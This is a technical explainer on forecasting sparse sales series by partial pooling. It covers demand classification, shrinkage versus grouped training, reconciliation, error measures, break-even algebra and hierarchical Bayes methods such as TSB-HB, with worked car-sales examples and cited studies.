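# Partial Pooling in Sparse Sales Forecasting: Grouping Series by Segment, Region and Sales Behaviour

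## Sparse sales series and the three ways to model them

A company that sells many products in many places needs a forecast for each product in each place, because it plans stock, production and deliveries at that level. Each forecast is based on a time series, which records the sales of one item in one place over time, such as monthly sales of one car variant in one country. A large company has thousands of these series, and most are short, low in volume or full of zeros. A forecaster can estimate a separate model for each series, estimate one model from all the series together, or take an approach in between, in which related series share information. Statisticians call this sharing pooling, and they call the in-between approach partial pooling.

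An estate-car variant that sold 36 units in Portugal last year, with monthly sales of 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, 3, 0, 2, 6, 3, 4 and 3, averaged three a month. If buyers arrive independently and each takes one car, monthly sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The twelve-month average then has a standard error of √(3/12) = 0.5 cars, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from two to four cars a month.

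Seasonality is a worse problem. July had no sales and September had six, but a variant with no seasonality could well have this record. If monthly sales are Poisson with a constant mean of three, the chance of at least one empty month in a year is 46%, and the chance of at least one month with six or more sales is 65%. A second year of data barely helps, because each calendar month then has only two observations. Their average has a standard error of √(3/2) = 1.2 cars, or 41% of the mean, which is too large to reveal a real seasonal swing of 20%. For a car that sells 100 a month, the standard error after two years is 7%, so the same swing stands out.

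Some of the error would remain even with perfect estimates. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) treats the Poisson distribution as an approximate limit on how sharp a grocery forecast can be. By that standard, an average error of about 70% of sales is excellent for a product that sells one unit a day, while 20% is disappointing for one that sells 100. For a car that sells three units a month, the expected error is 45% even if the forecaster knows the true rate exactly. Real sales usually vary more than this because the chance of a purchase changes and some customers buy several units at once. Pooling cannot reduce this part of the error, but it can improve the estimates of level, trend and season if there are related series to draw on, such as sales of the same car in Spain or of other estate cars in Portugal.

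### The sales hierarchy

The Portuguese series is part of the variant's total across Europe, of all estate-car sales in Portugal, and of the company's total. The sales hierarchy is the set of levels at which the same sales are added up, from a single item in a single place to the whole company. It can contain many series. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes a public forecasting contest on sales data from the American retailer Walmart with 42,840 series, of which 30,490 were at the lowest level and the other 12,350 were sums of them.

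Groupings in a hierarchy are nested when each member of one level belongs to exactly one member of the level above, as an item belongs to one category and a store to one state. They are crossed when neither contains the other, as with item and country, since one variant sells in many countries and one country buys many variants. In a nested structure, the forecaster mainly has to decide how far up the hierarchy to pool. In a crossed one, the Portuguese series for a variant is related to two groups that may be informative about different things: series for the same variant abroad, which share its launch date and facelift, and series for other variants in Portugal, which share its holidays and tax year.

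Sales series have fewer zeros at higher levels of aggregation. In *Large Scale Hierarchical Industrial Demand Time-Series Forecasting incorporating Sparsity*, Kamarthi, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that at a chemical manufacturer with over ten thousand products, series for single products and customers had many zeros and the aggregates far fewer. Probability explains much of this. If ten independent series each have no sales in 60% of months, their total has no sales in only 0.6% of months.

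### What "sparse" means

Forecasters use the word for at least three conditions, and a series can have one without the others.

"Sparse" sometimes means that a series has many zeros, but the cutoff varies. *Why do zeroes happen?* (Svetunkov and Sroginis, 2025) reports that practitioners switch to special methods at arbitrary thresholds of 10%, 15% or 20% zeros, while *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark of 38 forecasting methods, uses thresholds of 30% and 80%. The cause of the zeros also matters, because zero sales while a product is out of stock don't show whether customers wanted it.

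A series can also lack data because its history is short. A product launched eight months ago may sell thousands of units a month, with no zeros, and still have no observations for four of the twelve calendar months.

The Portuguese estate car sold in low volume but had only one month without sales in the year. Low volume leads to many zeros only when average sales fall to around one per period or below. Zeros can also occur without low volume. A spare part that a customer orders twice a year, 200 at a time, sells 400 units a year but has ten empty months. The share of zeros depends on the length of the period too. At three cars a month, or about 0.1 a day, 5% of months and 90% of days have no sales. Adding daily sales into monthly totals removes zeros without adding information about the underlying rate, which is still estimated from 36 cars.

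### Four classes of demand

The standard classification uses two measures. The average inter-demand interval (ADI) is the number of periods divided by the number of periods with sales, so an ADI of 1 means sales in every period. The squared coefficient of variation (CV²) is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, using only periods with sales. The cut-offs are 1.32 for ADI and 0.49 for CV². Each invented series below totals 36 cars sold over twelve months.

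| Class | ADI | CV² | Example | Its ADI and CV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | below 1.32 | below 0.49 | 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, 3, 0, 2, 6, 3, 4, 3 | 1.09 and 0.17 |
| Intermittent | above 1.32 | below 0.49 | 0, 6, 0, 5, 7, 0, 0, 6, 0, 5, 0, 7 | 2.00 and 0.02 |
| Erratic | below 1.32 | above 0.49 | 1, 1, 9, 1, 2, 1, 10, 1, 1, 2, 6, 1 | 1.00 and 1.15 |
| Lumpy | above 1.32 | above 0.49 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 20, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 13 | 3.00 and 0.77 |

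The estate car is classed as smooth, which shows that the label has little to do with how easy a series is to forecast. For Poisson sales, the expected CV² of the non-zero periods never rises above about 0.30, whatever the rate, so a reasonably long series for a slow seller with a constant rate is almost always smooth or intermittent. An erratic series has some further source of variation, such as a launch, a promotion or a bulk order. In *Automobile demand forecasting*, Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025) found that 79% of a German car maker's series at the lowest level were erratic and none were intermittent or lumpy. Most of those series therefore probably vary for reasons beyond chance, and "sparse" there cannot mean that they have many zeros.

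The cut-offs come from a comparison of two forecasting formulas, not from natural boundaries in the behaviour of demand. Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, started from Croston's method, which smooths the size of sales and the interval between them separately and then divides the first by the second. Two of the three had already shown that the result is biased and proposed a correction. Together they derived the theoretical mean squared error of both versions and compared them. With an ADI above 1.32 or a CV² above 0.49, the corrected version should always have the smaller error at realistic settings. When both measures are lower, neither version always has the smaller error, and they assigned the region to Croston's original because it usually does. They checked the rule on 3,000 series from the automotive industry, each 24 months long.

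The classes therefore serve to choose between two formulas, but most later users apply them for other purposes. Long, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, sort an e-commerce company's series by these cut-offs and fit models to each class separately. They acknowledge that they use neither of the methods for which the cut-offs were derived, and they keep the cut-offs because other papers use them. This may still work, since series in different classes do differ, but the derivation gives no reason to think that 1.32 is a good place to divide series for pooling.

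Whether CV² includes days without sales can also change a series' class. Long and colleagues define CV² through the mean and standard deviation of daily sales, without restricting it to days with a sale. Including the zeros raises the CV² of the intermittent series in the table from 0.02 to 1.04, which makes it lumpy. It is therefore worth checking the definition before comparing class shares between studies.

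### No pooling, full pooling, partial pooling

No pooling means fitting a separate model, also called a local model, to each series using only that series' data. The model can reflect the peculiarities of its series, but a short series provides little data to estimate it. A model with a level, a trend and eleven free seasonal factors has thirteen parameters to estimate, and two years of monthly sales provide only 24 observations. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that local estimation is typically reliable only for models with few free parameters, whereas a neural network with millions of them can be trained successfully on a large enough set of related series.

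Full pooling means one model with the same parameters for every series, also called a global model. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, describe the local approach as fitting a separate function to each series and the global approach as fitting the same function to all. Forecasts from a shared function can still differ, because each series has its own sales history. Suppose the function is 0.3 times last month's sales plus 0.7 times the average of the last twelve months. The estate car, which sold 3 last month and averaged 3 over the year, gets a forecast of 3. A popular hatchback that sold 40 last month and averaged 30 gets 33. Statistics textbooks often illustrate full pooling with a cruder model, which is responsible for much of its bad reputation. In that model the shared parameter is the mean itself, so the estate car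 and the hatchback would get the same forecast, somewhere in the middle.

Partial pooling is any approach between these two. The term has two uses, which are easy to confuse because both involve groups of similar series.

In statistics, partial pooling means shrinkage: the forecaster estimates each series separately and pulls the estimate towards its group's average, more strongly where data are few. Moon, Song and Lee (2019), in *Mixed pooling of seasonality for time series forecasting*, explain that the members of a group share hyperparameters (the parameters of the distribution from which their own parameters come) but not the parameters themselves. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, give the weight on a series' own average as n/(n + κ), where n is the number of observations and κ is larger when single series are noisy and the group's members are alike. Suppose κ is 4, the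 group average is four cars a month and one car variant averages two. After four months, the variant's own average gets a weight of one half and the estimate is 3. After twelve months, the weight is three quarters and the estimate is 2.5. Because the weight rises gradually, the forecaster does not have to decide when the variant has enough data to be estimated without the group.

In machine-learning forecasting, partial pooling usually means grouped training, in which the forecaster divides the series into pools and trains one shared model on each. Godahewa and colleagues (2020) call this a "middle ground" between global and local approaches in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*. All series in a pool have the same parameters, as in full pooling, and series outside the pool don't affect them. The degree of sharing depends on the number of pools, ranging from full pooling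 with a single pool to no pooling with one pool per series.

Shrinkage pulls a new variant's estimates strongly towards the group average and those of an established variant in the same group only slightly. Grouped training uses the same fitted model for both, so their forecasts differ only through inputs such as recent sales. Moon and colleagues object that training a separate model for each cluster is inflexible because it allows no partial divisions. However, grouped training works with almost any forecasting algorithm, while shrinkage needs a model whose parameters can sensibly be averaged. The two methods can also be combined. Bai and Chu shrink each item towards the average of its pool and use past data to choose whether the pools should be one global group, the four demand classes or clusters found by an algorithm.

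### Pooling and reconciliation

Reconciliation also uses the sales hierarchy and is often mistaken for pooling, but it adjusts finished forecasts so that they add up across levels. Suppose separate models forecast 2.6 cars for Portugal, 7.1 for Spain and 11.2 for the two together. The country forecasts sum to 9.7, which is 1.5 less than the combined forecast. A bottom-up approach discards the 11.2 and reports 9.7. A top-down approach keeps the 11.2 and splits it by historical shares, so if Portugal has had a quarter of sales, it gets 2.8 and Spain gets 8.4. Optimal reconciliation changes all three numbers. Its simplest version, least squares, makes the forecasts add up with the smallest total squared change, which gives 3.1 for Portugal, 7.6 for Spain and 10.7 for the two together.

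Whether reconciliation shares information between series depends on what counts as sharing. Long and colleagues point out that forecasters have traditionally used hierarchies to bring seasonal patterns down from the aggregates into noisy low-level series, and a top-down split does this. Kamarthi and colleagues object that reconciling forecasts after they are made cannot pass information between the underlying forecasts. In the example, reconciliation moved the Portuguese forecast from 2.6 to 3.1, perhaps for the better, but the model that produced the 2.6 still has the same poor estimate of the seasonal pattern. Pooling would have changed that estimate. A forecaster can both pool and reconcile, and *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) builds shrinkage directly onto the sales hierarchy, so that parent and child series draw their parameters from a common distribution.

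The word "hierarchical" has two meanings here. In statistics, a "hierarchical model" is a shrinkage model, whereas "hierarchical time series" are series that add up to totals. Moon and colleagues note that the second term does not necessarily imply partial pooling.

### Three measures of error

Suppose the forecaster predicts sales of three estate cars in each of the next four months, and actual sales are 5, 2, 4 and 5. The errors, actual minus forecast, are 2, −1, 1 and 2. Nahrendorf and colleagues define three measures that apply here.

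The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) compares the forecast's errors with those of a last-value forecast, which repeats the previous month, on the training data. This scaling makes slow and fast sellers comparable. The forecast's squared errors average 10/4 = 2.5. In the twelve months of history, the squared month-to-month changes add up to 76 over eleven changes, an average of 6.91, so the RMSSE is √(2.5/6.91) = 0.60. A value below 1 does not necessarily mean that the forecast has found a pattern. When sales are pure noise around a constant mean, the difference between two months has twice the variance of a single month, so forecasting the mean scores about 0.71.

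WMAPE, the weighted mean absolute percentage error, is the total absolute error divided by total actual sales, here 6/16 = 37.5%. It is the easiest of the three to explain to a manager but also the easiest to misread, because the error a good forecast can achieve depends heavily on sales volume. For this variant, 37.5% over four months is better than the 45% that a forecast based on perfect knowledge of a constant rate of three would average, so the result reflects luck more than the quality of the forecast. When most periods have no sales, a forecast of zero can even have the lowest absolute error.

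Forecast bias is the total of actual minus forecast, divided by total actual sales, which here is 4/16 = 25%. A positive value means the forecasts were too low, and a company that used them to plan would have been four cars short. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so forecasts can be badly wrong every month and still have zero bias, and Nahrendorf and colleagues use it only as a sanity check alongside the other measures.

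## When a shared model beats separate models

A shared model beats separate models when the chance error it removes is larger than the error it adds by treating unlike series as alike. A separate model of the Portuguese estate car is fitted to only 36 sales, so chance distorts its estimates. A model shared with other cars has far more data, but it describes a typical car, and the estate car may not be typical. For the simplest forecast, a series' mean, a few lines of algebra give the size of both errors.

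### Estimating a single mean

Suppose each series has a constant true mean, which the forecaster estimates from n months of sales. Monthly sales vary around that mean with variance σ², the within-series variance. The true means of different series vary around the overall mean with variance τ², the between-series variance.

The separate estimate is the series' own average. Averaging n independent months divides the variance by n, so the expected squared error is σ²/n. The shared estimate is the average of all the series. With many series, the monthly noise almost cancels out, leaving an error equal to the distance between one series' true mean and the overall mean. The expected squared error is then about τ², however many months of data there are.

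In an example where σ² = 16 and τ² = 4, a month's sales typically differ from their mean by four cars, and the true means typically differ from the overall mean by two. With two months of data, the separate estimate has an expected squared error of 16/2 = 8, compared with 4 for the shared estimate. With twelve months, the separate estimate's error falls to 1.33, while the shared estimate's stays at 4. The two errors are equal when σ²/n = τ², or n = σ²/τ², which is four months here.

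The forecaster can also mix the two estimates. With a weight w on the series' own average and 1 − w on the overall mean, the expected squared error is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ², because the noise in a series' sales is unrelated to how far its true mean lies from the others. The best weight is τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), which gives an error equal to the product of the two estimates' errors divided by their sum. This is (8 × 4)/(8 + 4) = 2.67 at two months and (1.33 × 4)/(1.33 + 4) = 1 at twelve months. The best mix always has a smaller error than either estimate alone, and at break-even it halves the error from 4 to 2.

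Dividing through by τ² turns the best weight into n/(n + σ²/τ²). This is the shrinkage weight n/(n + κ) that Bai and Chu use, so κ is the break-even number of months. The weight need not be exact. At four months the best weight is one half, but a weight of a quarter or three quarters gives an error of 2.5, still well below 4. The formula doesn't require the true means to follow a bell curve, since it uses only their variance. *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) obtains the same kind of weighted average for regression models by minimising squared error directly, without assuming a common distribution for the parameters.

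These figures measure the error in the estimated mean. The error in a forecast of next month's sales also includes that month's own noise, which adds 16 to every figure. With two months of data, the forecast error is 24 for the separate estimate, 20 for the shared one and 18.67 for the best mix. Compared with the separate estimate, the best mix cuts the estimation error by two thirds but the forecast error by only 22%. At twelve months it cuts the forecast error from 17.33 to 17, or 2%, which would be hard to detect in a test. A small measured gain in forecast accuracy can therefore come with a large improvement in the estimates.

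### Break-even for levels and for seasons

With Poisson sales, break-even comes sooner for series that sell more. If the average series sells μ a month and the true means differ by a proportion c of μ, then σ² = μ, τ² = c²μ², and break-even comes after 1/(c²μ) months. If the true means of similar variants differ by 30%, break-even comes after 3.7 months for cars that sell three a month, a few days for cars that sell 100 a month, and 44 months for an item that sells once every four months. Real sales vary more than Poisson sales, so break-even comes later in all three cases.

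The same reasoning applies to each parameter of a model, but the break-even point can differ greatly between parameters. A forecaster observes each calendar month only once a year. For a car that sells three a month, one month's sales have a relative variance of 1/3. If the true seasonal patterns of estate cars in Portugal differ from one another by about 10%, a relative variance of 0.01, a separate seasonal estimate takes 33 years to become as accurate as the shared one. For a car that sells 100 a month, it takes one year.

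After two years, the estate car's own data would therefore get a weight of 87% in estimating its level but only 6% in estimating its seasonal pattern. Using one degree of pooling for the whole model means compromising between the two. Estimating each series' level from its own data and sharing a seasonal pattern across the group avoids much of that compromise.

### Measuring how much series really differ

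The formulas depend on τ², which has to be estimated. The variance of the series' averages is too high an estimate because the averages also contain noise, which makes their variance τ² + σ²/n. With two months of data, that is 4 + 8 = 12, three times the true τ². Short series therefore look more different from one another than they are, and a forecaster who judges by their averages will pool too little. Subtracting an estimate of σ²/n, calculated from the month-to-month scatter within each series, corrects for this.

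*Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (Kutta, Schumann and Dette, 2025) bases a formal comparison on this correction. It studies regression models in which each series has its own slopes (the effects of predictors such as price). The difference between separate and pooled forecast errors depends on the noise in the separate estimates, the noise in the pooled estimate, and the error from ignoring real differences in slopes. With N series and T periods, the noise in the separate estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the noise in the pooled estimate in proportion to 1/(NT). The observed spread of the separate estimates is approximately the real differences plus the noise in those estimates. Subtracting that noise once leaves the real differences, and subtracting it again gives the pooled error minus the separate error. In the example, 12 − 2 × 8 = −4, which is the pooled error of 4 minus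 the separate error of 8. The paper then puts a confidence interval around this number, and an interval entirely below zero favours pooling.

Their argument also implies that a test of whether all series are identical is a poor guide to whether to pool. With enough series, the test detects even trivial differences, and the forecaster concludes that pooling is wrong. Even with the nontrivial differences in the example, the shared mean has half the error at two months.

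Kutta and colleagues tested the interval only on simulated data. With 500 series and moderate correlation between successive errors, a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference 87% of the time at 15 periods and 96% at 30. Their theory requires the number of series to grow more slowly than the square of the number of periods. The interval is probably a poor fit for a company with thousands of products and two years of monthly data, since 24² is only 576.

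### Similar series or enough data

A forecaster need not choose between one series and all of them. Suppose a pool contains m series whose true means vary by τw² within the pool, and the forecaster uses the pool's average for every member. The average of the m true means misses a given member's mean by τw²(1 − 1/m) in expected square, where the factor 1 − 1/m appears because the member is itself part of the average. The noise in the pool's average adds σ²/(mn). The total error is

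τw²(1 − 1/m) + σ²/(mn).

Let τw² = 1, a quarter of the variance across the whole data set, with σ² = 16 as before. With two months of data, a pool of ten series has an error of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, and a pool of three has an error of 0.67 + 2.67 = 3.33. The series in the smaller pool are just as similar, but there are too few of them to average out the noise.

| Estimate | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
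|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own average | 8.00 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| One mean for all series | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Best mix of own average and overall mean | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Average of a pool of 3 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Average of a pool of 10 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Best mix of own average and a pool of 10 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Making the series in the small pool more similar does not reduce the noise. A pool of three series with identical true means would still have an error of 2.67 at two months, all of it noise. A stricter definition of "similar" also usually leaves fewer series to pool. For example, estate cars in Portugal with the same engine make a more uniform pool than all estate cars in Portugal, but a smaller one.

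The error equals τw² + (σ²/n − τw²)/m, so the benefit of adding series shrinks quickly as the pool grows. With two months of data, enlarging the pool from three series to ten reduces the error by 1.63. Enlarging it from ten to fifty would reduce the error by another 0.56 if the new series were as similar as the existing ones. If the larger pool had a within-pool variance of 2, its error would be 2.12, higher than that of the pool of ten.

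A pool's average beats the series' own average as long as τw² is smaller than σ²/n, regardless of the pool's size m. Better grouping therefore moves break-even from four months for the whole data set to 16 months for these pools. By 24 months the series' own average is more accurate than either pool's average, but combining it with the average of the pool of ten still reduces the error from 0.67 to 0.43.

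These figures assume that the noise in one series is independent of the noise in the others. But the same strikes, tax changes and bad winters affect car sales across a country. If the noise in any two series has a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten series removes much less of it, and the pool's error at two months is 3.86 instead of 1.7. That is still below the separate estimate's error of 8, but break-even falls from 16 months to about 11. Pooling by country combines the series most likely to share such shocks.

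### One function for unrelated series

A shared function of past sales is less restrictive than a shared mean. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that, in principle, a single function can produce the same forecasts as any set of separate models, even if the series have nothing in common.

One function can produce the same forecasts as 1,000 separate models, each fitted to its own series. If every history is a different list of numbers, the function can assign to each the forecast its separate model would have made. A lookup table or a sufficiently complicated polynomial could do this. If two histories are identical, a separate forecasting method also gives both the same forecast, because it has the same data to work from. The result depends on forecasting each series from its own past. A single function of temperature alone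 cannot predict both ice-cream and umbrella sales, because they need different forecasts at the same temperature.

The shared function must take each series' whole history as its input. If it uses only the last six months, it must give the same forecast to two spare parts that sold nothing in that time, even if one sold steadily the year before and the other has never sold more than a unit. Separate models fitted to the full histories can give them different forecasts. Sparse series are especially likely to have identical recent sales because they contain many zeros. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore recommend that a shared model use more past observations than a separate one would.

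The existence of such a function does not mean that a forecaster will find it in a limited amount of data. For that question they compare how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the data used for fitting. Let K be the number of series, N the effective number of observations in each (fewer than the actual number if successive months are correlated) and H the number of candidate functions from which the forecaster chooses. Errors lie on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is below

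√[(ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2NK)],

where C is the total number of possible choices. For one shared function, C = H. For separate models, the forecaster makes a choice for every series, so C = H^K, that is, H multiplied by itself K times.

With 1,000 series, 24 effective observations each, 1,000 candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the bound on the excess error is 0.38 for separate models and 0.015 for a shared one. Even if the shared model is chosen from 10^300 candidates, the bound is only 0.12. A shared model can therefore be much more complicated than any of the separate models it replaces and still carry less risk of overfitting, or fitting past noise that will not recur. Pools fall in between, with a bound of 0.04 for ten pools and a choice among the same 1,000 functions for each.

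These bounds describe a worst case and are very loose. A forecaster can infer almost nothing about next month's accuracy from an excess of 0.38 on a scale that ends at 1, so the bounds are useful for comparing approaches instead. Even then, a better bound does not guarantee a better forecast, as Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out. The comparison concerns the average error over all series, and it assumes that the series are independent and that the shared model fits the past as well as the separate models do. For a single series, the comparison favours the separate model, which has only that series to fit. A shared model may therefore forecast the car maker's best-selling hatchback less accurately even if it reduces the average error across the range.

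Their experiments support the argument about overfitting. One linear model with 25 coefficients, shared by 617 monthly series from an old forecasting competition, beat standard methods fitted to each series separately. One of those methods needed about 1,600 parameters to cover the same series. Across several competition data sets, the separate models fitted past data more closely than the shared models did, but their errors grew more on new data.

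A shared model can also be too simple. On 100,000 series ranging from hourly to yearly, a linear model restricted to the last twelve observations had a mean absolute scaled error of 0.93, where a naive seasonal forecast scores about 1. The separate methods scored between 0.76 and 0.77. A shared neural network scored 0.81, and training one network for each data frequency lowered this to 0.76. A single network did equally well when given the frequency and other features of each series as inputs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but a model that uses only a few past observations and has no other information about the series may be unable to represent it.

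Montero-Manso and Hyndman randomly divided the series in each data set into ten pools and fitted a linear model to each pool. On most of the data sets, these models beat a single shared linear model, even though the series within each pool had no special similarity. The single model was too simple, and ten models are more flexible than one. A forecaster's clusters may beat a shared model for the same reason, and not because the series within them are similar. Comparing the clusters with random pools of the same size would show whether the similarity helps.

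Their results for sparse sales are less consistent. A longer memory improved the shared linear model on most data sets but made it worse on monthly car-part sales and a retailer's weekly product data, which both contain many zeros. They have no good explanation for this. On both of these data sets, shared models with a short memory still beat the separate models by a wide margin. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, found that a small shared neural network consistently beat separate models on more than 40,000 sales and parts series with zeros.

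Hybrid models add a few parameters for each series to an otherwise shared model. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that this choice can change the results drastically. Adding enough of these parameters undoes the sharing. For example, a linear model that gives every series its own indicator and its own effect of past sales is equivalent to a collection of separate models.

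### Evidence from house prices and inflation

The simple formulas assume that the forecaster estimates one mean. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, extend them to regression models with several predictors. Separate and pooled forecasts share the error that would remain if every coefficient were known. Separate estimation adds h/T, where T is the number of periods and h measures the noise in the coefficients. Pooled estimation adds Δ, which measures how much the true coefficients differ. With many series, pooling has the lower average error if Δ is smaller than h/T. When the only coefficient is a mean, h is σ² and Δ is τ², which gives the same break-even rule as before. As T grows, h/T shrinks towards zero but Δ does not, so separate models eventually become as accurate as a pooled one unless the coefficients are identical.

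When a model includes predictors, h depends on the situation in which the forecast is made. With one predictor, h is roughly σ²(1 + z²), where z is the predictor's distance from its past average in standard deviations. With σ² = 16 and twelve months of data, a separate model's estimation error is 1.33 in a month with an average price and 6.67 when the discount is two standard deviations deeper than usual. The separate model is therefore least reliable for the promotions that planners most want to forecast. A pooled model also does worse in such months if customers respond differently to discounts on different products, because differences in slope matter more the further the price is from normal.

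Pesaran and colleagues compared pooled and separate models in simulations with 100 series and predictors one standard deviation from their averages. When the slopes were identical, pooling reduced the mean squared error by about a quarter at 20 observations per series. When the slopes differed strongly, pooling increased the error by 5% at 20 observations and by 57% at 100.

They then compared the methods on two real data sets, neither of which contains sales. One covers quarterly changes in real house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, and the other covers monthly inflation in 187 components of the US consumer price index. They estimated every model on the latest 60 observations and forecast one period ahead, which gave 128 forecasts for each area and up to 599 for each price component.

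Besides the separate and pooled forecasts, they tested a version in which each series has its own level but all share the same slopes. They also tested two ways of mixing. The first, combination, takes a weighted average of the separate and pooled forecasts, with either one weight for all series or a weight for each. The formula for a common weight is close to Δ/(Δ + h/T), the counterpart of the best mix for a mean. The second, empirical Bayes, shrinks each series' coefficients towards the average by an amount estimated from the data. The table gives each method's average squared error relative to that of separate models, and the share of series for which it was the best or worst of the eight methods.

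| Method | House prices: error | Best | Worst | Inflation: error | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.00 | under 1% | 57% | 1.00 | under 1% | 44% |
| Pooled | 0.92 | 12% | 16% | 0.88 | 20% | 40% |
| Own level, shared slopes | 0.94 | 6% | 25% | 0.88 | 0% | 17% |
| Combination, one weight | 0.92 | 16% | 0% | 0.93 | 13% | 0% |
| Combination, weight per series | 0.92 | 4% | under 1% | 0.90 | 20% | 0% |
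| Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 19% | under 1% | 0.89 | 39% | 0% |

For house prices, the published shares of areas in which each of the eight methods was best add up to 69%, so that column probably contains a mistake. The shares of areas in which each method was worst add up to 100%.

Separate models were the worst choice for about half of the series and almost never the best. Pooling was better on average but risky. On the inflation data, its average error was 12% below that of separate models, yet it beat them on only 44% of the components, so the average gain must have come from a minority of series with large errors. By the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether the difference between two forecasts' errors could be due to chance, pooling was significantly better on 35 components and significantly worse on 60.

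Empirical Bayes kept almost all of the average gain and avoided most of the risk. It beat the separate models in 94% of the metropolitan areas and on 98% of the price components. It was significantly better for 209 areas and 134 components, and significantly worse for two areas and no components. Combinations with a weight for each series were about as safe. Pesaran and colleagues describe these methods as insurance against poor performance, and the last column of the table fits that description. They also found that averaging the separate and pooled forecasts with equal weights did quite well on both data sets, as we would expect given that the mixing formula tolerates a wrong weight.

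The advantage of pooling depended on the predictors' values, as the theory implies. For house prices, when the predictors were close to their averages, the squared error of the pooled forecast was 16% higher than that of separate models, while the error of empirical Bayes was still 4% or 5% lower.

These results carry over to sales only in part. House prices and inflation have no zeros, and many car variants never reach 60 observations. Shorter histories make separate estimates noisier, which favours pooling. But products differ in volume, age and promotion far more than consumer price components differ in their dynamics, which increases Δ. The theory also assumes stable behaviour over time, which a product launch or a facelift violates. The theory extends to groups known in advance, such as product categories or countries, if each group is large and the dependence between its members is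 weak.

With a short sales history, the method should also subtract the noise in the separate coefficients when it estimates the variation between series from their spread. Pesaran and colleagues don't subtract it, which does little harm with 60 observations. In the example with σ² = 16 and τ² = 4, leaving the noise in at two months would put the between-series variance at 12 and give the series' own average a weight of 60% instead of 33%. The expected error would be 3.52, compared with 2.67 for the best mix and 4 for the shared mean. At twelve months, the error would be 1.01 instead of 1.

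## Shrinkage models for sparse sales

Unlike the house prices and inflation rates on which Pesaran and colleagues tested shrinkage, daily sales of a slow-moving product are mostly zero, and a day with a sale may bring one unit or fifty. Shrinkage models for such series usually estimate the chance of a sale and its size separately, because a short history contains much more evidence about the chance than about the size.

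### How a hierarchical model works

In a hierarchical model, each series has its own parameters, such as the chance that a product sells on a given day. The model treats these parameters as draws from a group distribution, and the forecaster estimates that distribution's average and spread from all the series together. Bayes' rule combines the group distribution with the sales of each series, which shrinks that series' parameter estimates toward the group average.

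The forecaster estimates the spread in products' true chances of selling on a given day by subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance, as for average monthly sales. Suppose a thousand products, each with 30 days of history, sell on an average of 20% of days, and their shares of selling days have a standard deviation of 0.113. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.073, so the standard deviation of the true chances is √(0.113² − 0.073²), or about 0.09.

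Charles Stein showed in 1956 that when a statistician estimates three or more averages at once from normally distributed data, pulling the sample averages towards a common point gives a smaller expected total squared error than using them unchanged, whatever the true values are. In 1961 he and Willard James published a formula for how far to pull them. Herbert Robbins introduced the name empirical Bayes in 1956 for methods that estimate the group distribution from the data. In 1972 Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith applied the hierarchical approach to regression, treating the coefficients of related regressions as draws from a common distribution.

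An empirical Bayes forecaster estimates the group's average and spread once and then treats them as known. A fully Bayesian forecaster gives them probability distributions and averages over the plausible values, usually by simulation. The two approaches hardly differ with thousands of series, but empirical Bayes understates the uncertainty when there are only a handful.

### TSB-HB

Bai and Chu proposed TSB-HB in the first version of *When Does Pooling Pay?* in November 2025. The name combines hierarchical Bayes with TSB, a method that Teunter, Syntetos and Babai published in 2011. TSB estimates each item's chance of a sale and the size of its sales, then multiplies them to get the forecast. It updates the chance every day and the size only on days with a sale, so the forecast falls with every day without a sale. Croston's method updates only when there is a sale, so its forecast for a discontinued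 item never falls.

TSB-HB still multiplies the chance of a sale by the size of that sale, but it replaces the running estimates with fixed values for each item and shrinks these towards the average of all the series.

For the chance of a sale, the group distribution is a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1. Its average is the panel average m, and its prior strength φ is larger when the items are more alike. An item that sold on c of its n days gets the estimate

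(c + φm)/(n + φ).

Suppose an item sold on 2 days out of 30, in a panel where the average share of selling days is 0.2 and the prior strength φ is 20. The group distribution has the same effect as 20 extra days of history with sales on 4 of them, so the estimate is (2 + 4)/(30 + 20) = 0.12, compared with 0.067 from the item's own data. The weight on the item's own data is n/(n + φ) = 0.6, so φ has the same role here as κ had for a mean. An item with the same share of selling days over a longer period, 20 out of 300, would get a weight of 0.94 and an estimate of 0.075.

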